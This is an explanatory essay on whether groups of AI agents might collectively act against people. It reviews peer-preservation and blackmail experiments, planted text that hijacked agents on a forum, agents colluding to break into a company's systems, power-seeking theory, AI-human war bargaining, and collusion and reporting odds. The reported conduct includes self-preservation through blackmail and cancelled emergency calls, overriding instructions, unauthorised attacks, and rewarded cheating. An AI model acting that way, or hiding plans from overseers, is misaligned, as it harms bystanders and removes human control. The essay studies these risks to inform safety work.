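A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, tested whether models protect AI in particular. It kept the relationship history the same but replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the rate of protection did not differ significantly between the AI and the person. This is evidence against solidarity among AIs and is consistent with a general reluctance to harm a trusted colleague. But with 50 runs each for the AI and the person, and rates near 50%, a single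 comparison has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the test could miss a moderate preference for AI.

The replication confirmed that five models favour trusted peers, though Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original study's by more than 20 percentage points. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 protected a peer, its written reasoning mentioned the conflict with its task and gave a justification, so it was not simply confused about its instructions.

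In the follow-up, the second server had room for either the peer's weights or a file that a human partner needed, such as research data or visa papers. In some runs, models moved company files to make room for both. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to delete the company's archive of customer transactions from that server. These runs show how loyalty to two partners can harm a third party, but because they are single runs, they don't show how often a model would put its peer first.

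### From hostile words to harm

A model trained on human fiction can easily write a hostile post on request. But posts on Moltbook were also input for agents that could send messages, manage inboxes and complete purchases. Ning Li cites researchers at the Simula Research Laboratory who found that 2.6% of the site's content contained text designed to hijack the agents that read it. An agent that obeyed such text could do real damage without having formed any opinion of people, because it would be carrying out a decision made by whoever planted the text.

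A measured bias toward model-written text can harm people even if the agents are not hostile and have not agreed on anything. Suppose a job application has to pass three independent rounds of screening by models. If each round accepts 60% of model-written applications and 40% of equally good human-written ones, 21.6% of the model-written applications pass all three rounds, compared with 6.4% of the human-written ones. An employer could correct this by changing the screening, and no agent would have a reason to resist.

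The models that protected their peers went further, because they used tools to override an instruction. But each acted alone, in a simulated company, to protect a peer rather than to hurt anyone. OpenAI's agents helped one another attack a real company, but they did it to pass a test. For hostile talk on a forum to become a harmful collective decision, agents would have to still hold the opinion while they work, find others willing to act on it, and keep to it even when it conflicted with their instructions.

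## Would a group of capable agents gain by acting against people, and could it hold together?

A group of agents can gain by acting against people even if it doesn't dislike them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought its systems might help them pass a test, and agents with a different task might have wanted the same access. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, gather resources and resist changes to their goals, almost whatever those goals were. In 2012 Bostrom gave the idea its usual form, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means. An AI that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips both do better with more computers, and neither can continue if someone turns it off. Under the orthogonality thesis, an AI could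 have almost any final goal, so people who worry about AI rely on instrumental convergence to predict what it would do.

Agents that disagree about what is ultimately worth doing could still support the same plan, because each needs what the plan would bring. But if they all want the same computers, they are also rivals and would have to settle who gets them.

### What the theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) expresses part of this idea mathematically. It describes an environment as a list of states, the actions an agent can take in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible over time.

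Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: turned off, in room A or in room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to these states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the agent does best by avoiding shutdown. With 99 rooms, being off has the highest reward in only 1% of assignments. The theorem extends this reasoning to more complicated environments. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, then for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

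Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve many different goals, and measure it as the best result an agent could get, averaged over many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that leads to only one outcome has a power of 1/2, while a state that lets the agent choose between two has a power of 2/3, because the agent can pick the higher reward. In Pac-Man, a dead player has only one possible future, so avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even those unrelated to the game's usual score.

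The theorem covers optimal policies in finite environments, and real models are not optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many other ways of making decisions, as long as changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. A more serious limit is that the theorem counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards for a purpose. Staying switched on is also different from taking control of other people's resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

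### From useful to worth seizing

*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* describes a distinction, drawn by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, between the claim that power would help with many goals and the further claim that superintelligent agents will pursue it. Similarly, a master key to every building in town would help a plumber, but few plumbers try to steal one. The second claim also depends on what the agent must give up to get power, what it risks by trying, and what else it cares about.

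In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options later. He did not find a general bias towards everything else on Bostrom's list, and he concluded that these tendencies at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. War leaves much to chance, so the first bias could make such an agent less likely to start one.

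Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also objects to using such theorems as evidence that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but warns that the claim may predict little, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states also seek power but need not destroy all their competitors, since they may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

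*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be perfectly rational in how it pursues its goals without preserving them. If so, rationality alone would not keep the members of a group committed to a common aim.

In experiments, models sometimes harm people to stay in operation. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes tests in which Anthropic gave 16 models control of the email at a fictional company. In one test, the model learned that an executive called Kyle planned to replace it and was having an affair. Five leading models tried to blackmail him in 79% to 96% of runs. In another, Kyle was trapped in a room running out of oxygen, and the models cancelled the emergency call about 60% of the time on average. Misconduct almost disappeared when there was no threat of replacement and no conflict of goals.

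These results fit instrumental convergence better than general hostility to people. However, the set-up left the models, which were from 2025, few options besides accepting replacement or doing harm. The models also behaved better when they suspected a test. Each acted alone, without having to find accomplices.

### When fighting pays

Even an agent that wants more power may do better by making a deal than by fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies a standard model from international relations, in which two sides dispute a fixed stock of resources. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of the stock and the winner takes what is left, so in principle there is always some division that both sides prefer to war.

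Let p be the AIs' chance of winning, and let each side lose c by fighting, measured as a share of the total. The AIs can expect p − c from war, and people can expect 1 − p − c. Both sides therefore prefer peace to war if the AIs' share is between

p − c and p + c

If the AIs would win a war with a probability of 0.7 and each side would lose 0.1 of the total by fighting, the AIs expect 0.6 from war and people expect 0.2. Both sides would therefore do better with any deal that gives the AIs between 0.6 and 0.8 of the total. Goldstein instead treats war as destroying a fraction of the total. If it destroys 20%, the range is 0.56 to 0.76, which is just as wide.

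Such a peace might be better for people than war, but giving up 60% of the world's resources would still be a disaster by most standards. The model assumes that the AIs' aims conflict with people's and that the AIs can act together.

Goldstein thinks wars between AIs and people could be especially likely because the two sides may misjudge each other's strength. Suppose the AIs think they have a 70% chance of winning, people think the AIs have only a 30% chance, and each side expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. The AIs expect to get 60% from fighting, so they will accept no less in a bargain. People also expect 60%, so they will leave the AIs no more than 40%. No bargain can satisfy both. With these losses, that happens whenever the AIs' estimate of their own chance of winning exceeds people's estimate of it by more than 20 percentage points.

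Such a gap is easy to imagine, because a score on a multiple-choice exam doesn't show how likely an AI is to win a war, and there has never been a war between people and AIs to learn from. Either side might also bluff. Some people may refuse to believe that software could fight them at all, and so would see no reason to bargain.

### Promises that neither side can trust

Even if both sides agree about their strength today, they may expect it to change. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95. They could then expect 0.85 from war, so people could keep at most 0.15. People can expect more, 0.2, by fighting now. The AIs might promise to leave people 0.3 forever, but people know that the AIs would later gain by breaking the promise. The AIs can also foresee an early attack by people and attack first. Goldstein compares this with Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear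 reactor in 1981, which was meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger.

The comparison between 0.15 and 0.2 leaves out what people would enjoy before the change. Suppose the shares are yearly incomes, the losses from war are permanent, and peace would let people keep everything for one more year. Over that year and the following N years, peace would give them 1 + 0.15N, and war would give them 0.2(1 + N). War gives them more only if N is greater than 16. A power shift is therefore most dangerous when it happens quickly and people care a lot about the distant future. Goldstein notes that bargaining can often prevent war when power shifts gradually, but he expects some AI capabilities to improve in sudden jumps.

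Some compromises would change the balance of power. If AIs accept an off-switch, they become weaker in every later dispute. If people let AIs improve themselves a little, the AIs become a little stronger and can ask for more. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in capability and measuring AI systems better. A cap would keep p steady, and better measurement would help both sides agree on its value.

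A war between people and AIs could also escalate because the two sides lack shared limits. People who fight each other can treat a coastline or the first use of a nuclear weapon as an obvious limit. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for people to spare in return. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is then the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too.

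### Could trade and legal rights keep the peace?

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law makes conflict between people and AIs more likely. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it if its goals are wrong, and the state would help if the AI resisted. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did.

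Threatening punishment would not help much, because an AI that already expects deletion has little left to lose. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with suitable payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's example, people can offer AIs 1,500 for obeying and keep 3,500. This works because the AIs would get only 1,000 by attacking, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such offer works, because people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AIs from attacking and would be left with at most 2,999.

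Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another deal the next month. Courts can enforce small trades like these, and the prospect of many more gives both people and AIs something to lose by going to war. A contract that simply banned war would be useless, since the winner could destroy the courts.

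Trade must be worth a lot to prevent an attack. With the payoffs above, attacking a peaceful opponent gains 2,000 immediately, so each side must expect more than 2,000 from future trade. If trade brings a side 100 a year, it must be more than 95% likely to continue from each year to the next. A side that fears a sudden power shift might put the likelihood below 95%. Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that trade doesn't make peace the only stable outcome. If one side expects an attack, it still does better by attacking, so the law must also give each side reason to expect the other to cooperate.

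Salib and Goldstein argue that even an AI that is better than people at everything could gain from trading with them. This is their reply to the objection that a very powerful AI would have no reason to buy what it could take. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do 100 units of research or 50 of maintenance, and a person can do 1 of research or 5 of maintenance. If the person does 5 units of maintenance for the AI, the AI saves six minutes, enough for 10 more units of research. It could give the person 3 of those units and still gain 7.

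Salib and Goldstein accept that this reply has a limit. If the energy needed to keep the person alive for that hour could run the AI for more than six extra minutes, the AI would gain more by taking the energy. They also accept that an AI could use the wealth it earns to become powerful enough to win a war with little loss to itself. They would therefore forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, and would not give them a right to copy themselves or keep their activities private.

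Contracts may also offer little that serves the goals of present agents. OpenAI's agents in July were trying to pass a test that would soon be over, so a bank account would have been of little use to them. Contracts might do more for agents with lasting goals, but even then one AI could keep its agreements while another attacked. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, partly on the grounds that copies with identical goals act as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. A bargaining model can't be used to determine whether AIs can act as one.

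### Would somebody tell?

Goldstein thinks AIs could learn to act together in stages, perhaps beginning with labour strikes at companies that employ them, then pooling money and voting on common policies. They might not need a government, since loosely connected groups have fought many civil wars. But a secret attack is harder to organise than an open strike, because one informer could ruin it.

The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that collusion among varied AI systems is fragile. If systems differ in their knowledge, tasks and incentives, some will probably do better by refusing to join or by exposing the others. People can encourage this by having the systems check one another's work.

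The size of the group matters a great deal. Suppose n agents know about a plan, and each independently reports it with probability r. The chance that nobody reports it is

(1 − r)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of reporting the plan, it stays secret about 37% of the time. If each has a 1% chance, it stays secret only about once in 23,000 attempts. Training that makes each agent even slightly more willing to report could protect people well, if the agents decide independently.

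Someone also has to act on the report. If each agent has a 1% chance of reporting the plan but people take only one report in ten seriously, the plan again survives 37% of the time. OpenAI's staff had a warning about the agents' message board two weeks before the Hugging Face attack and saw no need to stop the run.

The risk of exposure would also make the AIs willing to accept a worse deal. If they would win a surprise attack with a probability of 0.7 but would certainly lose if anyone revealed it, a 37% chance of secrecy lowers their overall chance of winning to about 0.26. After subtracting 0.1 for the losses from fighting, they could expect only about 0.16 from an attack, so they would prefer peace with a share as low as 0.16, instead of the 0.6 they would require if secrecy were certain.

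Refusing to join a plan is less effective than reporting it. If a plan needs 500 of 1,000 agents, it can still go ahead if 400 refuse. In the intensive-care simulation run by Anthropic and the MATS Program, teams stopped messaging the agents that objected, so an agent that objects only to its peers may change nothing.

### When copies choose alike

The calculation changes if the agents are instances of one model, because whatever makes one keep quiet may make all of them keep quiet. A thousand instances may then be little more likely than one to expose a plan. The table shows how often a plan known to 1,000 agents stays secret.

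| How the agents decide | Each reports with probability 0.1% | Each reports with probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| All independently | 37% | 0.004% |
| Ten independent models, with 100 instances of each that all choose alike | 99% | 90% |
| All choose alike | 99.9% | 99% |

Real instances don't always choose alike, so they fall somewhere between the first and last rows. But even independent choices give limited protection if the reporting rate depends on the situation. Suppose that in nine situations out of ten no instance would report, and in the tenth each instance has a 1% chance of reporting. The average rate is 0.1%, as in the first column, but the plan stays secret 90% of the time rather than 37%.

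The July attack fits this pattern but does not prove it. None of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board told a human. If each agent had decided independently, this would have been very unlikely if each had a 1% chance of telling a human, but would have happened about 30% of the time if the chance was 0.1%. The agents may also have influenced one another, since each could see the others carrying on.

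Using models from several companies should make a group more like the varied systems Drexler describes. But it may add less variety than one would expect from the number of companies, because Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured whether they also withhold the same information.

Similarity can protect people as well. If a developer trains a model to report harmful plans in 99% of situations, and its instances all choose alike, they will keep a plan secret only 1% of the time. Developers could estimate the reporting rate by inviting single agents to join staged conspiracies. An agent that could not tell a staged invitation from a real one would also have a reason to refuse both.

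### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells Claude not to aid or collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in rogue behaviour. It also tells Claude to report such behaviour to the people it works for, even if they haven't asked. The constitution notes that instances with the same weights tend to make the same choices, so consistent mistakes compound.

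Human attempts to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and could fail when enough of them refused. AI could remove that check by doing their work, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts, as one of those people might have. The comparison holds only in part, because instances of Claude share the same training, while soldiers have different upbringings.

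The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, took a more general approach by telling models not to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves, evading shutdown or accumulating resources. A model that followed this rule would have no such goals to share with other AIs. The same passage told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. That restriction is reasonable because an agent that wrongly accuses someone can do serious harm. But developers need to make clear that an agent may still tell its own user or operator what other agents are doing.

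A written rule helps only if training makes the model follow it under pressure. OpenAI had published its Model Spec before July, but many of its agents joined the attack even though they knew their user had not authorised it. An agent whose training has sometimes rewarded cheating has learned habits that conflict with the rule.

### Two AIs make a deal

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes how AIs might agree to act against people. In one of its two endings, an American company and a Chinese one have each built a superintelligent AI whose aims conflict with people's. The two governments want a treaty to prevent war and let their AIs help negotiate it.

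The AIs make their own deal to design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which the governments believe will enforce the peace. It instead serves the aims of both AIs, in proportion to the power each had when they made the deal. Once it controls enough robots and factories, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in its way.

In the story, neither AI has to trust the other to keep its promises, because both help build the system that will carry out their agreement. Such an arrangement would be harder between people and AIs, since people cannot yet inspect a model's weights and tell what it will pursue. It is far from certain that two AIs could do so either, and in the story they must succeed without anyone exposing the plan.

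Earlier in the story, an instance of an older model monitoring the American company's newer one does alert people to evidence that the newer model is working against its developers. The company's oversight committee fears losing the lead over China and votes to keep using the newer model.

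## Does growing capability make harmful collective decisions more likely?

A group of agents can become better at carrying out a harmful plan without becoming more inclined to adopt one. Greater capability clearly gives agents more power, but its effect on their inclinations is much less certain because few experiments have measured it. The table shows how greater capability affects each of the six premises.

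| Premise | Effect of greater capability | What the evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents gather information | Strengthens it | Power |
| 2. They form opinions from it | Makes opinions more consistent, whatever they are | Consistency, not content |
| 3. The opinions converge | Mixed: larger groups can agree, but stronger models often resist a crowd when they can judge for themselves | Mostly harmless choices |
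| 4. The group acts on the result | Strengthens it, though long tasks still fail in unpredictable ways | Power |
| 5. The action harms people | Increases the damage a group could do, with an unknown effect on whether it would choose to | Very little on inclination |
| 6. People cannot stop it in time | Depends on whether supervision improves as fast as the agents do | Power, indirectly |

### How far capability has grown

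METR tests models on a large set of tasks and rates each task by how long people took to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. The increase from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years, close to the rate of one every four months that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original plot.

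In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as it can in coding and mathematics.

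A doubling of the task length that models can handle doesn't always represent the same progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are only slightly harder for models than those that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. About three of the eight doublings since GPT-4 were therefore relatively easy, and the later ones represented more progress.

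Time horizons may also exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a clear pass or fail. He says that, in OpenAI's internal data, the length of the real research tasks its models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He had little data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail.

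METR did get access to Anthropic's internal data that autumn. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain. The estimate covers well-defined tasks. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

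### Pooling what copies learn

Bengio's argument that superhuman AI is possible depends partly on the fact that AI models can be copied, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made a similar argument. People have to share what they learn by describing or demonstrating it, because no two brains have the same connections. Copies of one model have identical weights, so a developer can apply what one copy learns directly to the others.

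Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI agent each study the records of a different failed experiment. Each copy calculates small changes to its weights that would have improved its predictions. The developer averages these changes and applies them to all the copies, so each one benefits from 1,000 experiments after studying only one. Developers already divide the training of a single model among many machines similarly.

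Agents at work mostly don't learn like this, because their weights don't change. They can only share text, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board, unless the developer later trains the model on the record.

Pooled learning clearly strengthens the first premise. But it can spread a false lesson as easily as a true one, and it keeps the copies alike, so fewer may object when the rest are wrong. It also doesn't determine the copies' preferences. More capable models gave more consistent answers in the preference tests by Mazeika and colleagues, but consistent preferences can favor good outcomes or bad ones.

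### How many agents can agree?

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia studied how large a group of agents can be and still agree without a leader (*AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, *Science Advances*, 2026). Their 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describes the method. They tested ten GPT, Claude and Llama models from 2023 and 2024. The set-up was much like that of the later experiments on political opinions, except that the options were the letters "k" and "z". The researchers swapped the letters at random during each run so that an agent's slight preference for one letter could not decide the outcome.

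Groups of 50 agents running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agreed unanimously in all 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. The researchers also started with a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents, split it whenever its members failed to agree, and let each part try again. This produced smaller groups that could agree, including one of 25 agents.

From results at different sizes, De Marzo and colleagues estimated the largest group that could agree in a reasonable time.

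| Model | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 agents |
| GPT-4o | about 80 agents |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 agents |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest group tested |

There is a limit because each agent still has a small chance of picking "z" on its turn, even when nearly everyone in the group has chosen "k". If that chance is 2%, the probability that a group of 30 is unanimous at a given moment is about 0.98³⁰, or 55%. The probability is 13% for 100 agents and about one in 600 million for 1,000. Each additional agent multiplies the probability by 0.98, so it shrinks exponentially with group size, and the average wait for unanimity grows exponentially.

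The majority force β determines the size of that small chance. When almost everyone agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters. Unanimity comes easily when this number is below one, which requires

β > ½ ln N

A group of 30 therefore needs a β of about 1.7, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. Most models also followed the majority less closely in larger groups, so β fell as the required value rose.

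Poor counting doesn't fully explain why the weaker models followed the majority less reliably. When asked for the most frequent letter in a list of 501, with the two letters almost evenly balanced, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't reliably choose the more popular option when the list represented other agents' opinions.

More capable models generally had higher limits, but GPT-4o, though slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo, had a limit less than a tenth as high. The preprint describes the growth with capability as exponential, while the abstract of the published version says only that the limit "grows rapidly". This trend comes from ten old models, so it isn't a reliable guide to the agents of late 2026.

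The limits also depend on the set-up. Flint and colleagues found that nearly all groups, including large ones, agreed in the naming game, which rewards agents for matching. A University of Konstanz press release on AlphaGalileo, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, compares the limits in De Marzo's study with the 150 to 200 people who can supposedly socialise effectively without rigid rules. But people hold groups together through relationships, institutions and shared goals, as ScienceAlert points out, while De Marzo's agents saw only a list of letters.

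Unanimity is in one way too strict a test for harmful decisions, because a group can do harm without it. With β = 2, a group of 1,000 would almost never be unanimous, but about 98% of its members would favour the same option at any moment, which is more than enough to carry out most plans. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face even though hundreds of others on the same message board did not.

In another way the test is too easy, because agents can agree without cooperating. ScienceAlert notes that cooperation would require agents to divide work, understand what others know and pursue a common goal. De Marzo's agents did none of this, while OpenAI's agents did all three, with coordinators that handed out assignments. A group's ability to organise itself may therefore matter more than the number of agents that can spontaneously pick the same letter.

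### Do stronger models resist the crowd?

Following the majority is harmless when models are choosing between two meaningless letters. But *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports that two follow-up preprints suggest the same tendency can lead models to accept wrong answers and unsafe values. If the tendency grew with capability, stronger models would be easier for a majority to mislead.

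In the song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues, by contrast, more capable models tended to follow the crowd less. The agents could read the lyrics and had assigned musical tastes, so they could judge a song by more than its popularity. The experiment measured how far the crowd moved each of the 13 models from its independent choices. Hashemi and colleagues compared this with the model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science, problem-solving and work as an agent. When songs appeared in order of popularity, the crowd moved higher-scoring models much less. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. When agents saw the recommendation counts but the songs were in random order, the correlation was −0.55, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

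When songs were listed in order of popularity, GPT-5 was swayed about as much as people had been in the earlier music experiment. Gemma 3 4B, the lowest-scoring model, was swayed more than eight times as much. In its groups, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later agents' choices almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998), while a song's appeal to independent agents hardly mattered (0.118). In GPT-5's groups, the correlations were 0.889 and 0.815. Early choices still strongly influenced these groups, but songs that independent agents liked usually did well too.

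However, stronger models did not reliably correct a bad start. In the experiment with people, later choices moved back towards independent tastes in 15 of 16 groups. Among the models, later choices moved back in some groups and further away in others. When songs were shown in order of popularity, the models' average change was close to zero. A longer experiment might have shown more recovery.

It's also unclear whether general capability explains the difference. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had an average index score of 32, compared with 11.4 for the other eight. But the models also differed in size and training. Hashemi and colleagues expect models to become less susceptible on simple tasks as they improve, but warn that harder tasks, incentives to conform and social pressure could make them more susceptible.

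Stronger models may be better at using whatever information they have, which would explain both studies' results. When a model chooses between two meaningless letters, its only information is what others chose, so a capable model follows the majority. When it can read lyrics, it relies more on its own assessment.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *LLMs Trust Their Own*. They tested twelve models on nine tasks and found that each model tended to conform most on the tasks that were hardest for it. The six models that solved at least 70% of the tasks on their own conformed 10.4% of the time, compared with 32% for people in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments, in which everyone else in the group gave the same wrong answer. Across all twelve models, though, the link between ability and conformity was not statistically significant.

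*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) found no link between a model's capability and how often it conformed in simulated social situations. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, conformed 79% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest, conformed least, at 64%, and Llama 3.3 70B conformed 92% of the time. The paper suggests that how developers train a model matters more than its capability. A developer can't assume that a stronger model will conform less.

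Resistance on easy tasks may also matter less than it appears, because people give more capable agents harder work. An agent that no longer needs help with a simple program might still defer to others about whether a large computer network is safe to shut down.

A group could also lead a strong model to a bad decision gradually. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the leading models it tested conformed to peers whose answers were close to their own, but hardly moved towards distant answers. Ten peers were often no more persuasive than five. The paper concludes that a few agents could shift a model through a series of "small, plausible steps". For example, an agent that would refuse to disable a safety alarm might agree to silence it for one minute, then for ten, and then until the job is finished.

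### Consistent and random mistakes

A group with a harmful aim is most dangerous if it pursues the aim steadily. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether the failures of more capable models will look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like industrial accidents. They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between an agent's average result and the right one. Variance measures how much its results differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent should set a valve to 100. If it always chooses 110, its average squared error is 100, all of it from bias. If it chooses 90 half the time and 110 the other half, its average squared error is also 100, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0% for the first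 agent and 100% for the second.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family questions about science, general knowledge and safety, as well as real programming tasks. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the random share of its errors. Hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

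Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more random ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning they learned the correct target faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

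Larger models still made fewer errors overall. If a model's total error fell from 100 to 20 while the random share rose from 50% to 80%, the random part would fall from 50 to 16 and the consistent part from 50 to 4. A model can therefore become more incoherent, in that a larger share of its error is random, without becoming less reliable.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause unpredictable accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This is somewhat reassuring about the fourth premise, since an elaborate plan against people would require many steps toward the same goal. But the conclusion applies best to a single agent, because a group can reduce random errors by combining its members' judgements.

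Averaging answers from several instances of a model reduces their random error but not the bias they share. Suppose each instance has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 9, so 90% of its error is random. If nine instances with independent random errors average their answers, the variance falls to 1 and half of the error is random. With 90 instances, the random share falls to 9%. Hägele and colleagues observed this effect when they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini. They doubt that it helps much with actions in the world, because an agent often can't undo a first attempt and try again. But a group can compare plans before it acts. If its members share a wrong aim, the group may pursue that aim more steadily than any of them would alone. Using several different models would help less than one might hope, because more accurate models tend to share more of their mistakes.

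The result also depends on what training rewards. Hägele and colleagues believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, most of the remaining errors will be consistent ones, because a better model will pursue the rewarded goal more accurately. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating.

### More power to do harm, or more inclination?

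Most of this evidence is about what agents have the power to do. Experiments in which agents choose letters or songs can show how a group reaches agreement, but not whether stronger models would more readily agree to hurt people. Larger models express dislike of coercive power in questionnaires, which is encouraging but doesn't show how they would act. Stronger models also usually differ from weaker ones in training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability. A better experiment would train models of several sizes in the same way, then give groups of each size the same opportunity to gain something by harming people.

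Greater capability could increase the risk of harm even if agents became less inclined to cause it. Suppose a group has a 1% chance of attempting a harmful plan and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does. The chance of harm is 0.1%. If better training halves the chance of an attempt while greater capability raises the chance of success to 80%, the chance of harm rises to 0.4%. Training would have to cut the chance of an attempt by a factor of eight to keep the risk at 0.1%.

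OpenAI's agents in July wrote far more than people had time to read, so people's ability to stop such a group depends partly on how well they can use AI to supervise other AI. If capability rises suddenly, as Goldstein expects for some abilities, supervisors will have less time to adapt.

METR's latest results suggest that attackers could improve faster than supervisors. A program can check whether an agent has broken into a computer. Designing a test that would reveal a dangerous group of agents takes more judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. This was a small part of one evaluation, and models may improve at such work. Until they do, people will have to design most of these tests, while the agents they are testing keep getting better at tasks a program can check.
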